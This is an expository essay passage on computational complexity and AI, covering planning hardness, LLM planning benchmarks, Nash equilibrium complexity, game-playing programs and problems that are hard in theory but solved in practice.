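A good plan is usually enough, but settling for one instead of the best doesn't always make planning easier in the worst case. Suppose reaching the goal scores 1 and failing scores 0. A method that always achieved at least half of the best possible score would reach the goal whenever it was reachable, so it would answer Bylander's PSPACE-complete question of whether a plan exists.

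In 2001 Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk extended this kind of argument to several types of partly hidden decision process. They showed that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best unless P equals NP, PSPACE or EXPTIME, depending on the type. P and EXPTIME are known to differ, so for some types the result holds unconditionally. When the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost and some steps have negative costs, approximating that cost is undecidable. If every cost is positive, an algorithm can approximate it, but the worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

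Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng found a more encouraging result for processes whose state the planner can fully observe. Their sparse sampling method, published in 2002, needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state. The planner tries each action a few times in the simulator from the current state, then repeats this from each resulting state until it reaches the horizon. It then works backwards through the tree of samples to estimate which action is best now. After acting, it starts again from the new state.

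The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states. A world with $10^{90}$ states needs no more samples than one with a thousand, because the planner samples only states it might soon reach. However, the number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and ten samples of each, every additional step multiplies the work by 20, so looking five steps ahead takes about three million calls and looking ten steps ahead takes about ten trillion. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, ignoring no more than 1% of the possible total requires looking 44 steps ahead, which would take more than $10^{57}$ calls.

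Kearns and colleagues proved that some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable for any planner whose only access to the world is through a simulator. They imagined a tree of choices in which only one of the $2^H$ paths of length $H$ leads to a reward. No clues along the way show which path is right, so a planner has to try a large share of them. Real problems often contain such clues, and a planner with information about how its world works can use the clues to reject most paths without trying them.

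### Planners in practice

One successful approach translates planning into SAT. For a chosen number of time steps, the translation has a variable for each fact and each action at each step, and a formula that requires the actions to have their proper effects. A general SAT program then searches for values that satisfy the formula, and if none exist, the planner tries more steps. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes results that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012. On one airport traffic problem with 13,840 actions, his planner proved that no plan fits into 65 time steps and found one with 85, using a formula with 1.46 million variables and 142 million conditions. It solved a satellite problem with almost a million possible actions in 14.5 seconds, excluding translation time. Rintanen called these extreme cases, but even typical problems had up to a couple of million variables.

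These results are consistent with the theorems, because the planner succeeds on problems with fairly short plans and a lot of structure. The 20-disc Tower of Hanoi would need a copy of its facts for each of a million time steps, or nearly 300 million variables before counting the actions. Bylander later showed that most problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they are distributed.

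Language models were poor planners until recently. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several on 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Its latest version includes a model from 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked its plans. The conventional planners they were compared with had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

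| Planner or model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The second version of the test replaced all meaningful names with random strings, so that a model could not rely on knowing what a truck or a block is. This change does not affect conventional planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems than in the first version, although its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. Some of its plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729.

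Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, however long, which makes the task easy in principle in several of the domains. A lift, for instance, can deliver its passengers one at a time, and Gemini often solved block problems by putting every block on the table first. But in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, deciding whether a position has a solution is PSPACE-complete on boards of unlimited size. The best conventional planner solved 22 of 45 Sokoban problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15. Conventional planners also remain well ahead at finding shortest plans, and they often need only seconds on one processor, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

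Carrying out a long plan is a separate skill. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, produce all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. In earlier tests, single models that wrote out the whole solution had failed beyond five or six discs. Meyerson and colleagues made a separate request for each move, containing only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the request until one answer had been given three more times than any other.

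If each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a wrong move wins such a vote about once in a billion votes. The chance of any error in a million moves is then about 0.1%. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows that a system can follow a very long plan reliably, but not that it can find one.

### A planner that must sometimes decline

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no system can be accurate, trusted by some group of people and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may reply "don't know". A group trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate. The system reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. A planner that is accurate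 and trusted must therefore decline to answer some questions that have short proofs.

For planning, they adapt the halting argument. Given a deterministic system A, they write a program that stops if A answers that the program will run forever, and otherwise never stops. They then turn the program's run into a planning problem in which the states are the contents of the program's memory, the only move is the program's next step, and the goal is a state in which the program has stopped.

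If A reported that the goal was unreachable, the program would stop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never reports this, so the program never stops and the goal is unreachable. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this short proof, but A itself has to return "don't know".

The state space in this problem can be infinite, but there is a finite version. For any number $T$, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a network of about $T$ states in which a short proof shows that the goal is unreachable. The system must either run for almost $T$ steps or decline to answer. If $T$ is $10^{18}$ and the system takes a billion steps per second, answering takes about 30 years.

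The person in the proof only needs to assume that A is accurate, and another AI system that assumed this could give the same proof. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they accept that an accurate system could solve a vast number of useful problems. The theorem provides, for each system, one problem that refers to that system and is built to defeat it. This gives no reason to expect the system to fail at planning delivery routes or factory schedules. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that such self-reference may become less far-fetched as general-purpose systems call on one another.

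The definition of accuracy is also very strict, since a single wrong answer on any input violates it. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore prove a second result for systems that only have to be calibrated, meaning that the probability that the system answers "halts" must be within 0.25 of the true probability, and likewise for "does not halt". Random answers helped the reflective oracle but don't help here, because a program can run the system many times, estimate how often it answers "halts", and do the opposite. If the system always finishes its calculations, some program halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system only ever answers "don't know" about it. A new version of the system could learn to handle that program, but the same construction would produce another program that the new version can't handle.

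## The difficulty of computing equilibria and predicting rational opponents

A chess player sees the whole position and replies to a move the opponent has already made. In many other contests, rivals act at the same time or hide what they know. Suppose a thief can use either of two doors and a guard can watch only one. A thief who expects the guard at the front goes to the back. A guard who foresees this watches the back, a thief who foresees that goes to the front, and so on without end.

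This reasoning stops only at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two rational players who predict each other correctly must be at an equilibrium, because otherwise one of them would choose differently. A forecaster who knows only what the players want therefore seems to need to compute an equilibrium.

### Games of pure conflict

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Suppose Ruth and Colin each choose one of two options at the same time, and Colin pays Ruth the amount in the table. A negative amount means she pays him.

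| | Colin's first option | Colin's second option |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's first option | 2 | −1 |
| Ruth's second option | −1 | 1 |

Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who foresees it, so Ruth should randomise. If she plays her first option with probability $p$, she averages $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ against Colin's first option and $-p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p$ against his second. Colin will pick whichever is lower, so she does best where the two are equal, at $p = 2/5$. She then averages 0.2 whatever he does. By the same calculation, Colin should play his first option with probability 2/5, which holds her average to 0.2 whatever she does. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, and 0.2 is the value of the game.

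With more options, Ruth looks for the largest average payoff she can guarantee whichever option Colin picks. This gives one linear inequality for each of his options, and linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time. Roughgarden (2018) explains in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that players can also approach an equilibrium by trial and error. If each player favours the options that would have done best so far, their average strategies come within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the total number of options.

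Ruth does not have to predict Colin in this game. Her equilibrium strategy guarantees her 0.2 even if he is irrational, and any other equilibrium would give her the same amount because the game is zero-sum.

### Several equilibria

Most contests are not pure conflicts, and their equilibria are less helpful to a forecaster. Roughgarden gives the example of two friends choosing a restaurant without being able to talk. Ruth prefers Italian food and Colin prefers Thai. Eating together is worth 2 to the one who prefers the food and 1 to the other, and eating alone is worth nothing. In one equilibrium both go to the Italian restaurant, and in another both go to the Thai one. In a third, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, and they eat alone with probability 5/9.

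Someone who has computed all three equilibria still doesn't know where the friends will eat. Roughgarden notes that this limits the predictive power of Nash equilibria, regardless of how long they take to compute. A forecaster who only wants to rule out one of a rival's options could check whether the rival plays it in any equilibrium, but this is NP-hard even with two players, according to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023).

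### The end of the line

In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium. One version of the proof defines a function that takes the players' current strategies and shifts each one slightly towards a better reply. By Brouwer's theorem, which also guarantees self-fulfilling election forecasts, this function has a fixed point. At a fixed point, no player has a better reply, so the strategies form an equilibrium. The theorem does not give a fast way to find one.

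NP-completeness does not fit the problem of finding an equilibrium well, because it concerns questions whose answer may be yes or no, and an equilibrium always exists. In the early 1990s Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined a new class, **PPAD**, based on another search problem that always has a solution.

The input to this search, known as the end-of-the-line problem, is a pair of circuits. One computes a successor for each string of $m$ bits, and the other computes a predecessor. An arrow runs from $v$ to $w$ whenever $w$ is the successor of $v$ and $v$ is the predecessor of $w$. Every string then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. The string of all zeros is the start of a line, and the task is to find any other string at which a line starts or stops.

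For example, the arrows on three-bit strings might be 000 → 101 → 011 and 110 → 010. The strings 011, 110 and 010 are all correct answers. There is always at least one correct answer, because a line that starts must stop somewhere. But a line can pass through about $10^{30}$ 100-bit strings, and following it from the start would take too long. Finding the end of that particular line is PSPACE-complete. Accepting any end makes the problem easier, but no one knows a polynomial-time method for it.

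PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to the problem called End of the Line. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game belongs to PPAD because an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson developed in the 1960s follows a path of candidate strategies from a known starting point to an equilibrium. In the worst case, the algorithm takes exponentially many steps.

The converse took longer to prove. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. They allowed an exponentially small error because some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. Other proofs soon covered three players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved the same for two players, a case many researchers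 had expected to be easy. In their construction, the probabilities with which players choose their options represent the values in a calculation. Because no player can gain by changing strategy at an equilibrium, each value must follow correctly from the others, and the equilibrium therefore gives an end of a line.

Chen and colleagues also showed that the problem stays PPAD-complete even if the error only has to shrink as a power of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of options. Adding small random amounts to a hard game's payoffs does not make it easy either, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD in polynomial time. An earlier method does find equilibria in polynomial time when the payoffs are entirely random. Real contests have structure, so neither result directly shows how hard they are.

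No one has proved that PPAD-complete problems are hard, and they would be easy if P equalled NP. One reason to believe they are hard comes from cryptography. In 2022 Nir Bitansky and colleagues derived their hardness from two assumptions, one of which is that the repeated squaring in time-lock puzzles has no shortcut. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) gives similar evidence that Tarski fixed points are hard to find. These correspond to equilibria in games where each player wants to do more when the others do more.

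### Approximate equilibria

A forecaster might accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a simple way to compute one. They imagined drawing a random sample of options from each player's strategy in an exact equilibrium. If each sample contains about $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ options, where $n$ is the number available to each player, every option earns almost the same against the sample as against the original strategy. Playing the sampled options equally often is therefore an approximate equilibrium. A computer can find one without knowing the exact equilibrium by trying every possible pair of samples and checking each pair.

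This takes about $n^{(\log n)/\varepsilon^2}$ steps. For a fixed error, this is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It is still far from practical. With 1,000 options and an error of 0.1, each sample has about 700 entries even if we ignore the constant factor, and no computer could try more than a tiny share of the possible samples.

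The quasi-polynomial method doesn't use the game's structure, so many theorists expected a faster one. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) showed that for some fixed error there is probably none. He translated an end-of-the-line problem of size $n$ into a game in which each player has about $N = 2^{\sqrt{n}}$ options. The method takes about $N^{\log N}$ steps on this game, which is $2^{\sqrt{n} \cdot \sqrt{n}} = 2^n$. A substantially faster method for games would therefore solve the end-of-the-line problem in less than exponential time.

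The square root comes from how the players jointly describe a point with $n$ coordinates, which are laid out in a square grid. One player picks a row and states the values in it, and the other does the same for a column. Every row crosses every column, so both players always state a value for one shared cell, and the payoffs can depend on how those values compare. Each player states only $\sqrt{n}$ values, so each has only about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ options.

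Rubinstein's bound depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, a conjecture that the end-of-the-line problem needs roughly exponential time. Roughgarden called its plausibility "far from clear", although no one had a promising idea for refuting it. The recent algorithms that appear to refute the ordinary hypothesis for 3-SAT do not directly contradict the PPAD version. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the original wording of the PPAD version allows for speedups of that size.

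Under the same conjecture, Deng and colleagues prove that even for larger fixed errors, up to but not including 1, there is a number of players for which the problem still requires quasi-polynomial time. An error of 1 would allow any strategies. For two players, the best polynomial-time method they cite guarantees an error of about 0.31. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, adds a second conjecture and shows that the 2003 method is also close to the best possible when the error shrinks as the game grows. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) extends Rubinstein's bound to games that move through a series of states, where later rewards count for less.

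### Correlated equilibria

The difficulty largely disappears if the players can respond to a shared signal. In Roughgarden's example, two drivers meet at a crossroads. A driver who stops gets 0, one who goes while the other stops gets 1, and each gets −5 if both go. In the Nash equilibrium in which both randomise, each driver goes with probability 1/6, they crash one time in 36, and each averages 0. If a traffic light instead gives one of them green at random, the driver who sees green knows that the other sees red and does best to go, while the driver who sees red does best to stop. They never crash, and each averages 1/2.

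A correlated equilibrium is a rule that recommends an option to each player, such that no player gains by departing from the recommendation if the others follow theirs. It is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium because the unknowns are the probabilities of joint outcomes, such as "Ruth stops and Colin goes", and the conditions on them are linear. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so the probability of a joint outcome is a product of unknowns, one for each player. Linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, though that number grows exponentially with the number of players.

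Players can approach a correlated equilibrium without an outside signal to coordinate them. If they repeat a game and follow fairly simple rules for learning from their past payoffs, the record of their joint play comes close to a correlated equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds. A forecaster might therefore expect experienced players to be near one. This forecast rules out less than predicting a Nash equilibrium would, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium and there are usually many others.

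### Learning to predict a rational rival

Players who know only their own payoffs may be unable to reach a Nash equilibrium quickly even with unlimited computing power. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that two players with $N$ options each must exchange at least $N^c$ bits to find an approximate equilibrium, for some constant $c$ greater than zero. Mika Göös and Rubinstein later raised this bound to nearly $N^2$, about the number of entries in a player's payoff table. Unlike the bounds on computing time, this one does not depend on an unproven conjecture. It rules out fast learning in general, but players might still learn slowly.

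In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players of a repeated game can learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability to the other's real strategy. Suppose Colin believes that Ruth is using one of 100 strategies, gives each some probability, and updates these probabilities after every round. Strategies that predict her moves badly become less probable. If her real strategy is on his list, his forecasts along the actual course of play become accurate. If both players learn this way and always choose the best reply to their beliefs, their play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game.

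John Nachbar showed in 1997 how demanding that condition is. Suppose each player can learn to predict every strategy in a broad family that treats both players alike and includes simple variations on its members. In many games, the best reply for a player with such beliefs lies outside the family. For instance, a player who can learn to predict every strategy that looks back at most ten rounds must look back more than ten rounds to tell them apart. A rational player then plays a strategy that the other was not equipped to learn. The strategies built from reflective oracles, described earlier, avoid this problem, but ordinary programs can only approach them through a series of guesses.

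In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young found games in which perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other by any method. Their argument adds a tiny random amount to each payoff in a game. Suppose Ruth and Colin play their first game over and over with these new payoffs, which stay fixed. Each knows only their own payoffs and, for simplicity, cares only about the current round.

1. A rational player randomises only if both options look exactly equally good. With the original payoffs, this is true for Ruth if she thinks Colin will choose his first option with probability exactly 0.4. If her payoff of 2 becomes 2.01, the critical probability becomes $2/5.01$, or about 0.3992.
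2. For any given record of past play, her forecast of Colin's next move is a particular number. The chance that her random payoffs make the critical probability exactly equal to that number is zero. So she always has one best option and takes it, and the same is true of Colin.
3. If both forecast well, each is therefore almost certain what the other will do, and is right. But in every cell of the payoff table, one of the two would gain by switching. That player has either forecast badly or failed to act rationally.

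The argument depends on fixed payoffs. If they changed at random before every round, Colin's moves could look like tosses of a biased coin, and "40%" could be a correct forecast. The argument also depends on perfect rationality. Foster and Young later showed that players who make occasional small mistakes, and who test and replace their theories of each other, can stay close to equilibrium most of the time.

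Foster and Young rule out mutual prediction between equals who can only watch each other play. If each player's forecasts follow from a fixed rule, an outsider who knew both rules and both sets of payoffs could still work out every move in advance.

### Exploiting a rival's mistakes

If equilibria are hard to find or learn, real players may often not play them, and someone who models those players well can do better than an equilibrium strategy would. Suppose Colin plays his first option 50% of the time instead of 40%. Ruth's equilibrium strategy still earns her 0.2. If she notices his mistake and always plays her first option, she averages $3 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$. But she is now predictable, and once Colin switches to his second option she loses 1 every round. To exploit him safely, she also has to predict how soon he will notice.

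Strong players can be very far from equilibrium. In 2016 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested leading poker programs against a method that knew each program's strategy and looked for good replies to it. The programs lost more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. A player who folded every hand would have lost only 75. Human opponents had not found these weaknesses, partly because they could not inspect the programs' strategies.

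### Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

Games with hidden information are a practical test of how well computers handle opponents. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges an army and must work out what the enemy's pieces are. Generals.io is a fast online war game where players see only the area around their own territory. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. The table lists some notable results against people. Poker professionals consider a margin of 5 big blinds per 100 hands large.

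| Game | System | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker | Libratus, 2017 | four professionals, 120,000 hands | won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands |
| Six-player poker | Pluribus, 2019 | five professionals at a time, 10,000 hands | won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands |
| Stratego | DeepNash, 2022 | expert players, 50 games | won 84% of games |
| Diplomacy | Cicero, 2022 | 82 people, 40 games | average score 25.8%, against 12.4% for the people |
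| Generals.io | an agent from 2026 | the two strongest human players | won 189–67 and 32–18 |

Libratus, DeepNash and the Generals.io agent all play two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. An equilibrium of such a game can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game, but Stratego has an estimated $10^{535}$ states. Programs therefore approximate equilibria through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash learned this way and does not search ahead during play, because the opponent's pieces could be arranged in too many ways. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash ranked third among the human players on the Gravon games platform.

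Progress since then has been rapid and cheap. In November 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a Stratego program that plays far better than the best people and was trained for a few thousand dollars. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained the Generals.io agent for seven days on four graphics processors, using only wins and losses as feedback. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play. Of the two strongest people, one still won about a quarter of their games against it and the other about a third, so a superhuman player of such a game can still lose often.

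With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything, because the other players may be following different equilibria. The poker program Pluribus used self-play despite this and won, though the statistical uncertainty in its result is about half its winning margin.

Self-play worked less well in Diplomacy. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program from scratch for a version without negotiation. It was superhuman when only two countries played, but it did poorly in the seven-country game among programs trained to play like people, apparently because it had learned different conventions from theirs. Researchers later improved their programs' strategies while keeping them close to human play. Two of these programs ranked first and third in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people.

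Cicero, which Meta built for the full game, also learned from human play, using the records of about 125,000 online games. It used both the position and the conversation to predict what each player would do, then chose moves that were good replies to those predictions and wrote messages to match. It did not need to compute an equilibrium of the seven-player game, but the accuracy of its predictions depended on how closely its opponents played like the people in the records.

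## Problems hard in theory and solved in practice

Cicero is one of many programs that do well on problems theorists consider hard. A worst-case theorem rules out only a fast method that gives the exact answer for every input of every size. The inputs people have may be easier than the worst ones or share a structure that a method can exploit. An answer within 1% of the best may be good enough. The theorem also leaves open whether problems of the sizes people need are hard, as with chess on the usual board.

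### Logical formulas with millions of variables

SAT is NP-complete, but engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to find faults in chips and software. A solver guesses a value for one variable at a time and works out what each guess forces. Suppose a solver is timetabling a conference. It puts session A in slot 1, places 20 unrelated sessions, and then puts session C in slot 1. The rules now force both D and E into slot 2, which is impossible because they have the same speaker. A simple solver would just move C. Each time it later rearranged the 20 unrelated sessions, it would try C in slot 1 again and reach the same contradiction. If each of the 20 had two possible slots, this could happen a million times.

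In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah showed how a solver can learn from such a conflict. The solver traces the contradiction back to the guesses that caused it, A and C, and adds a rule that they can't both be in slot 1. It then jumps back past the 20 unrelated sessions and continues with the new rule. In 2001 a solver called Chaff made this much faster, partly by first guessing values for variables that had appeared in recent conflicts.

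Solvers now handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. Amazon reported in 2022 that its cloud division runs about a billion queries a day through programs based on these methods. Mathematicians use solvers too. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red or blue, three numbers of the same colour satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. There are more than $10^{2{,}300}$ colourings, but 800 processor cores finished the proof in about two days.

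According to lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, some formulas from practice still make solvers run in exponential time. Solvers can also fail on questions a child could answer, such as whether 11 people can each have their own room in a 10-room hotel. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the style of reasoning these solvers use, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of rooms. His theorem doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it applies only to resolution, and a method that can count answers the question at once.

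Random formulas are hard for a different reason. Suppose each clause picks three variables at random and rules out one of their eight possible settings. With $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the average number of solutions is $2^n (7/8)^m$, which falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable. Solutions usually disappear earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, but a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average above 1. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that solvers take longest near the ratio where solutions disappear. Solvers find a solution easily when there are far fewer clauses, and they reach contradictions sooner when there are far more.

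Methods borrowed from physics can solve random 3-SAT formulas with a million variables at a ratio of about 4.2 clauses per variable. Proving that a formula just above the threshold of 4.27 has no solution is much harder, and a solver that handles industrial formulas with millions of variables can fail on a random one with several hundred. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution almost always needs exponentially long proofs for such formulas. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* notes that it is only a hypothesis that random formulas near the threshold are hard for every method.

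### The travelling salesman

Finding the shortest delivery round is NP-hard, and Bellman's method is already far too slow for 60 stops. Yet David Applegate and colleagues solved an instance with 85,900 stops exactly in 2006, using about 136 years of processor time. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites this instance, in which the stops were points that a laser had to visit in making a computer chip.

Their method proves that a tour is the shortest without listing the others. For example, suppose six towns, which have 60 possible tours, form two groups of three, with distances of 1 km within a group and 10 km between groups. The method first drops the requirement that the tour be connected and requires only that every town has two chosen roads. The shortest choice is two separate triangles totalling 6 km, so no tour can be shorter than 6 km. The method then adds a rule that at least two chosen roads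 must link the groups, which is true of every tour. The shortest choice is now 24 km long and forms a single tour, so it must be the shortest tour.

For real instances, the simplified problem also lets a solution use a fraction of a road, which makes it a linear program. Solvers add many thousands of rules to raise the lower bound, and split the problem into cases when they run out of useful rules.

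The same lower bounds limit how much longer an imperfect tour can be than the shortest one. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was known by 2007 to be within 0.0474% of the shortest. That tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so the shortest could be at most about 3,600 kilometres shorter. In 2025 William Cook and colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which takes 178 days. It has slightly fewer stops than the 2006 instance, but it uses walking times on real streets instead of straight-line distances.

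### Linear programming

In linear programming, the method that worked in practice was slow in theory. Linear programming means finding the best values for quantities under linear constraints, such as the amounts of different animal feeds that make the cheapest mixture with enough protein. The allowed mixtures form a shape with flat sides. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from corner to corner of this shape, improving the result each time.

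In practice, the number of moves the simplex method needs to solve a linear programming problem is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty designed a distorted cube on which the method visits every corner, which takes about $10^{15}$ moves with 50 variables. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time method for linear programming, which showed that the problem itself was not hard but did not explain why the simplex method was fast.

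Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its bad worst cases. In their model, an adversary chooses the worst possible linear program, and then a small random amount is added to every number in it. They proved that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average over these random amounts, though the bound grows as the amounts shrink. Small errors in the data therefore almost always turn a bad case into one that the method solves quickly.

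Smoothed analysis does not fit real linear programs perfectly. Most of their entries are exactly zero, because most constraints involve only a few of the variables, and random noise would replace those zeros. Noise also does not help with every problem. Chen and colleagues showed that small random changes to the payoffs of two-player games do not make equilibria easy to find.

### Protein structure

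A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, the chain lies on a cubic grid and each amino acid either repels water or doesn't. The best fold puts as many water-repelling amino acids as possible next to each other. A chain of 100 amino acids has more than $10^{65}$ possible shapes on the grid. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best one is NP-hard.

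Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of real proteins without solving this problem. The network learned from about 170,000 measured structures and from comparisons between related proteins in different species. In a blind test in 2020, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

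The theorem covers every possible chain, but AlphaFold only has to work for chains like those evolution has produced. A protein that took years to fold would be useless to a cell, so natural selection removes many of the hard cases. Real proteins also don't always reach their lowest-energy arrangement. For example, the clumps that form in Alzheimer's disease can be more stable than the working protein. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and many proteins have parts with no fixed shape to predict.

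### Chess and Go

Generalised chess and Go are EXPTIME-complete, but on ordinary boards programs are far stronger than people. Stockfish is rated above 3,600 on lists for chess programs, while the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are only roughly comparable, but if they were the same, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in 100 games against Stockfish.

The chess program Stockfish searches many moves ahead and uses a small neural network to estimate who is winning where the search stops. It does not prove that its moves are the best. Computers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. In one of them, a perfect player needs 549 moves to force checkmate. The full game, which starts with 32 pieces, remains unsolved. Researchers have solved Go on a 5-by-5 board, but not on the usual 19-by-19 board.

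Strong average play can hide serious weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it lost to human amateurs. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program. Such positions are so rare in normal play that they barely affect KataGo's results, but an opponent who knows about them can create them repeatedly.

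### Ciphers and average-case hardness

Cipher designers need problems that are hard for almost every key, because users choose keys at random. NP-hardness does not guarantee this. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on an NP-hard puzzle, finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Their lists had to contain a hidden pattern so that the intended reader could decode the message. Adi Shamir used that pattern to break the basic scheme in 1982, without solving the puzzle in general.

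No one has found a comparable weakness in AES, the standard cipher for most internet traffic. A 128-bit AES key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. A machine that tested $10^{18}$ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and the best published attack on the full cipher is only a few times faster. No one has proved that AES is secure, so confidence in it rests on decades of failed attacks. Attackers usually look for an easier problem instead. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways intelligence agencies have obtained secrets without breaking the mathematics, such as stealing keys and tampering with computers during delivery.

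Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that secure ciphers exist. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described several possible worlds, all consistent with what theorists know. In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, and the hard instances take a long time to find. In Pessiland, random instances are hard, but nobody can produce a hard instance together with its solution, which a cipher requires. Most cryptographers believe that secure ciphers are possible.

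### Random problems beyond known methods

Some random problems are hard even though nobody designed them to be. Among a million people, where each pair know each other with probability one half, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else has about 33 members. A simple method goes through the people in order and keeps anyone who knows everyone already chosen, which gives a group of about 20. In 1976 Richard Karp asked for a fast method that finds groups larger than this method's by some fixed percentage as the population grows, and no one is known to have found one.

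David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan found a possible explanation in 2014, using a related problem about large groups of mutual strangers in networks with few links. Any two groups close to the maximum size share either many members or few, never an intermediate number, a pattern called the overlap gap property. Suppose someone gradually replaces the links of a random network until it is unrelated to the original. A method whose answer changes only slightly with each replacement must move gradually from its first group to an almost unrelated one. At some point its answer would share an intermediate number of members with the first group, which the overlap gap property rules out, so no such method can find groups close to the maximum size.

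The argument does not apply to unstable methods. Random systems of linear equations modulo 2 can also have an overlap gap, but eliminating one unknown at a time solves them quickly. Elimination is unstable because changing a single equation can alter the whole answer.

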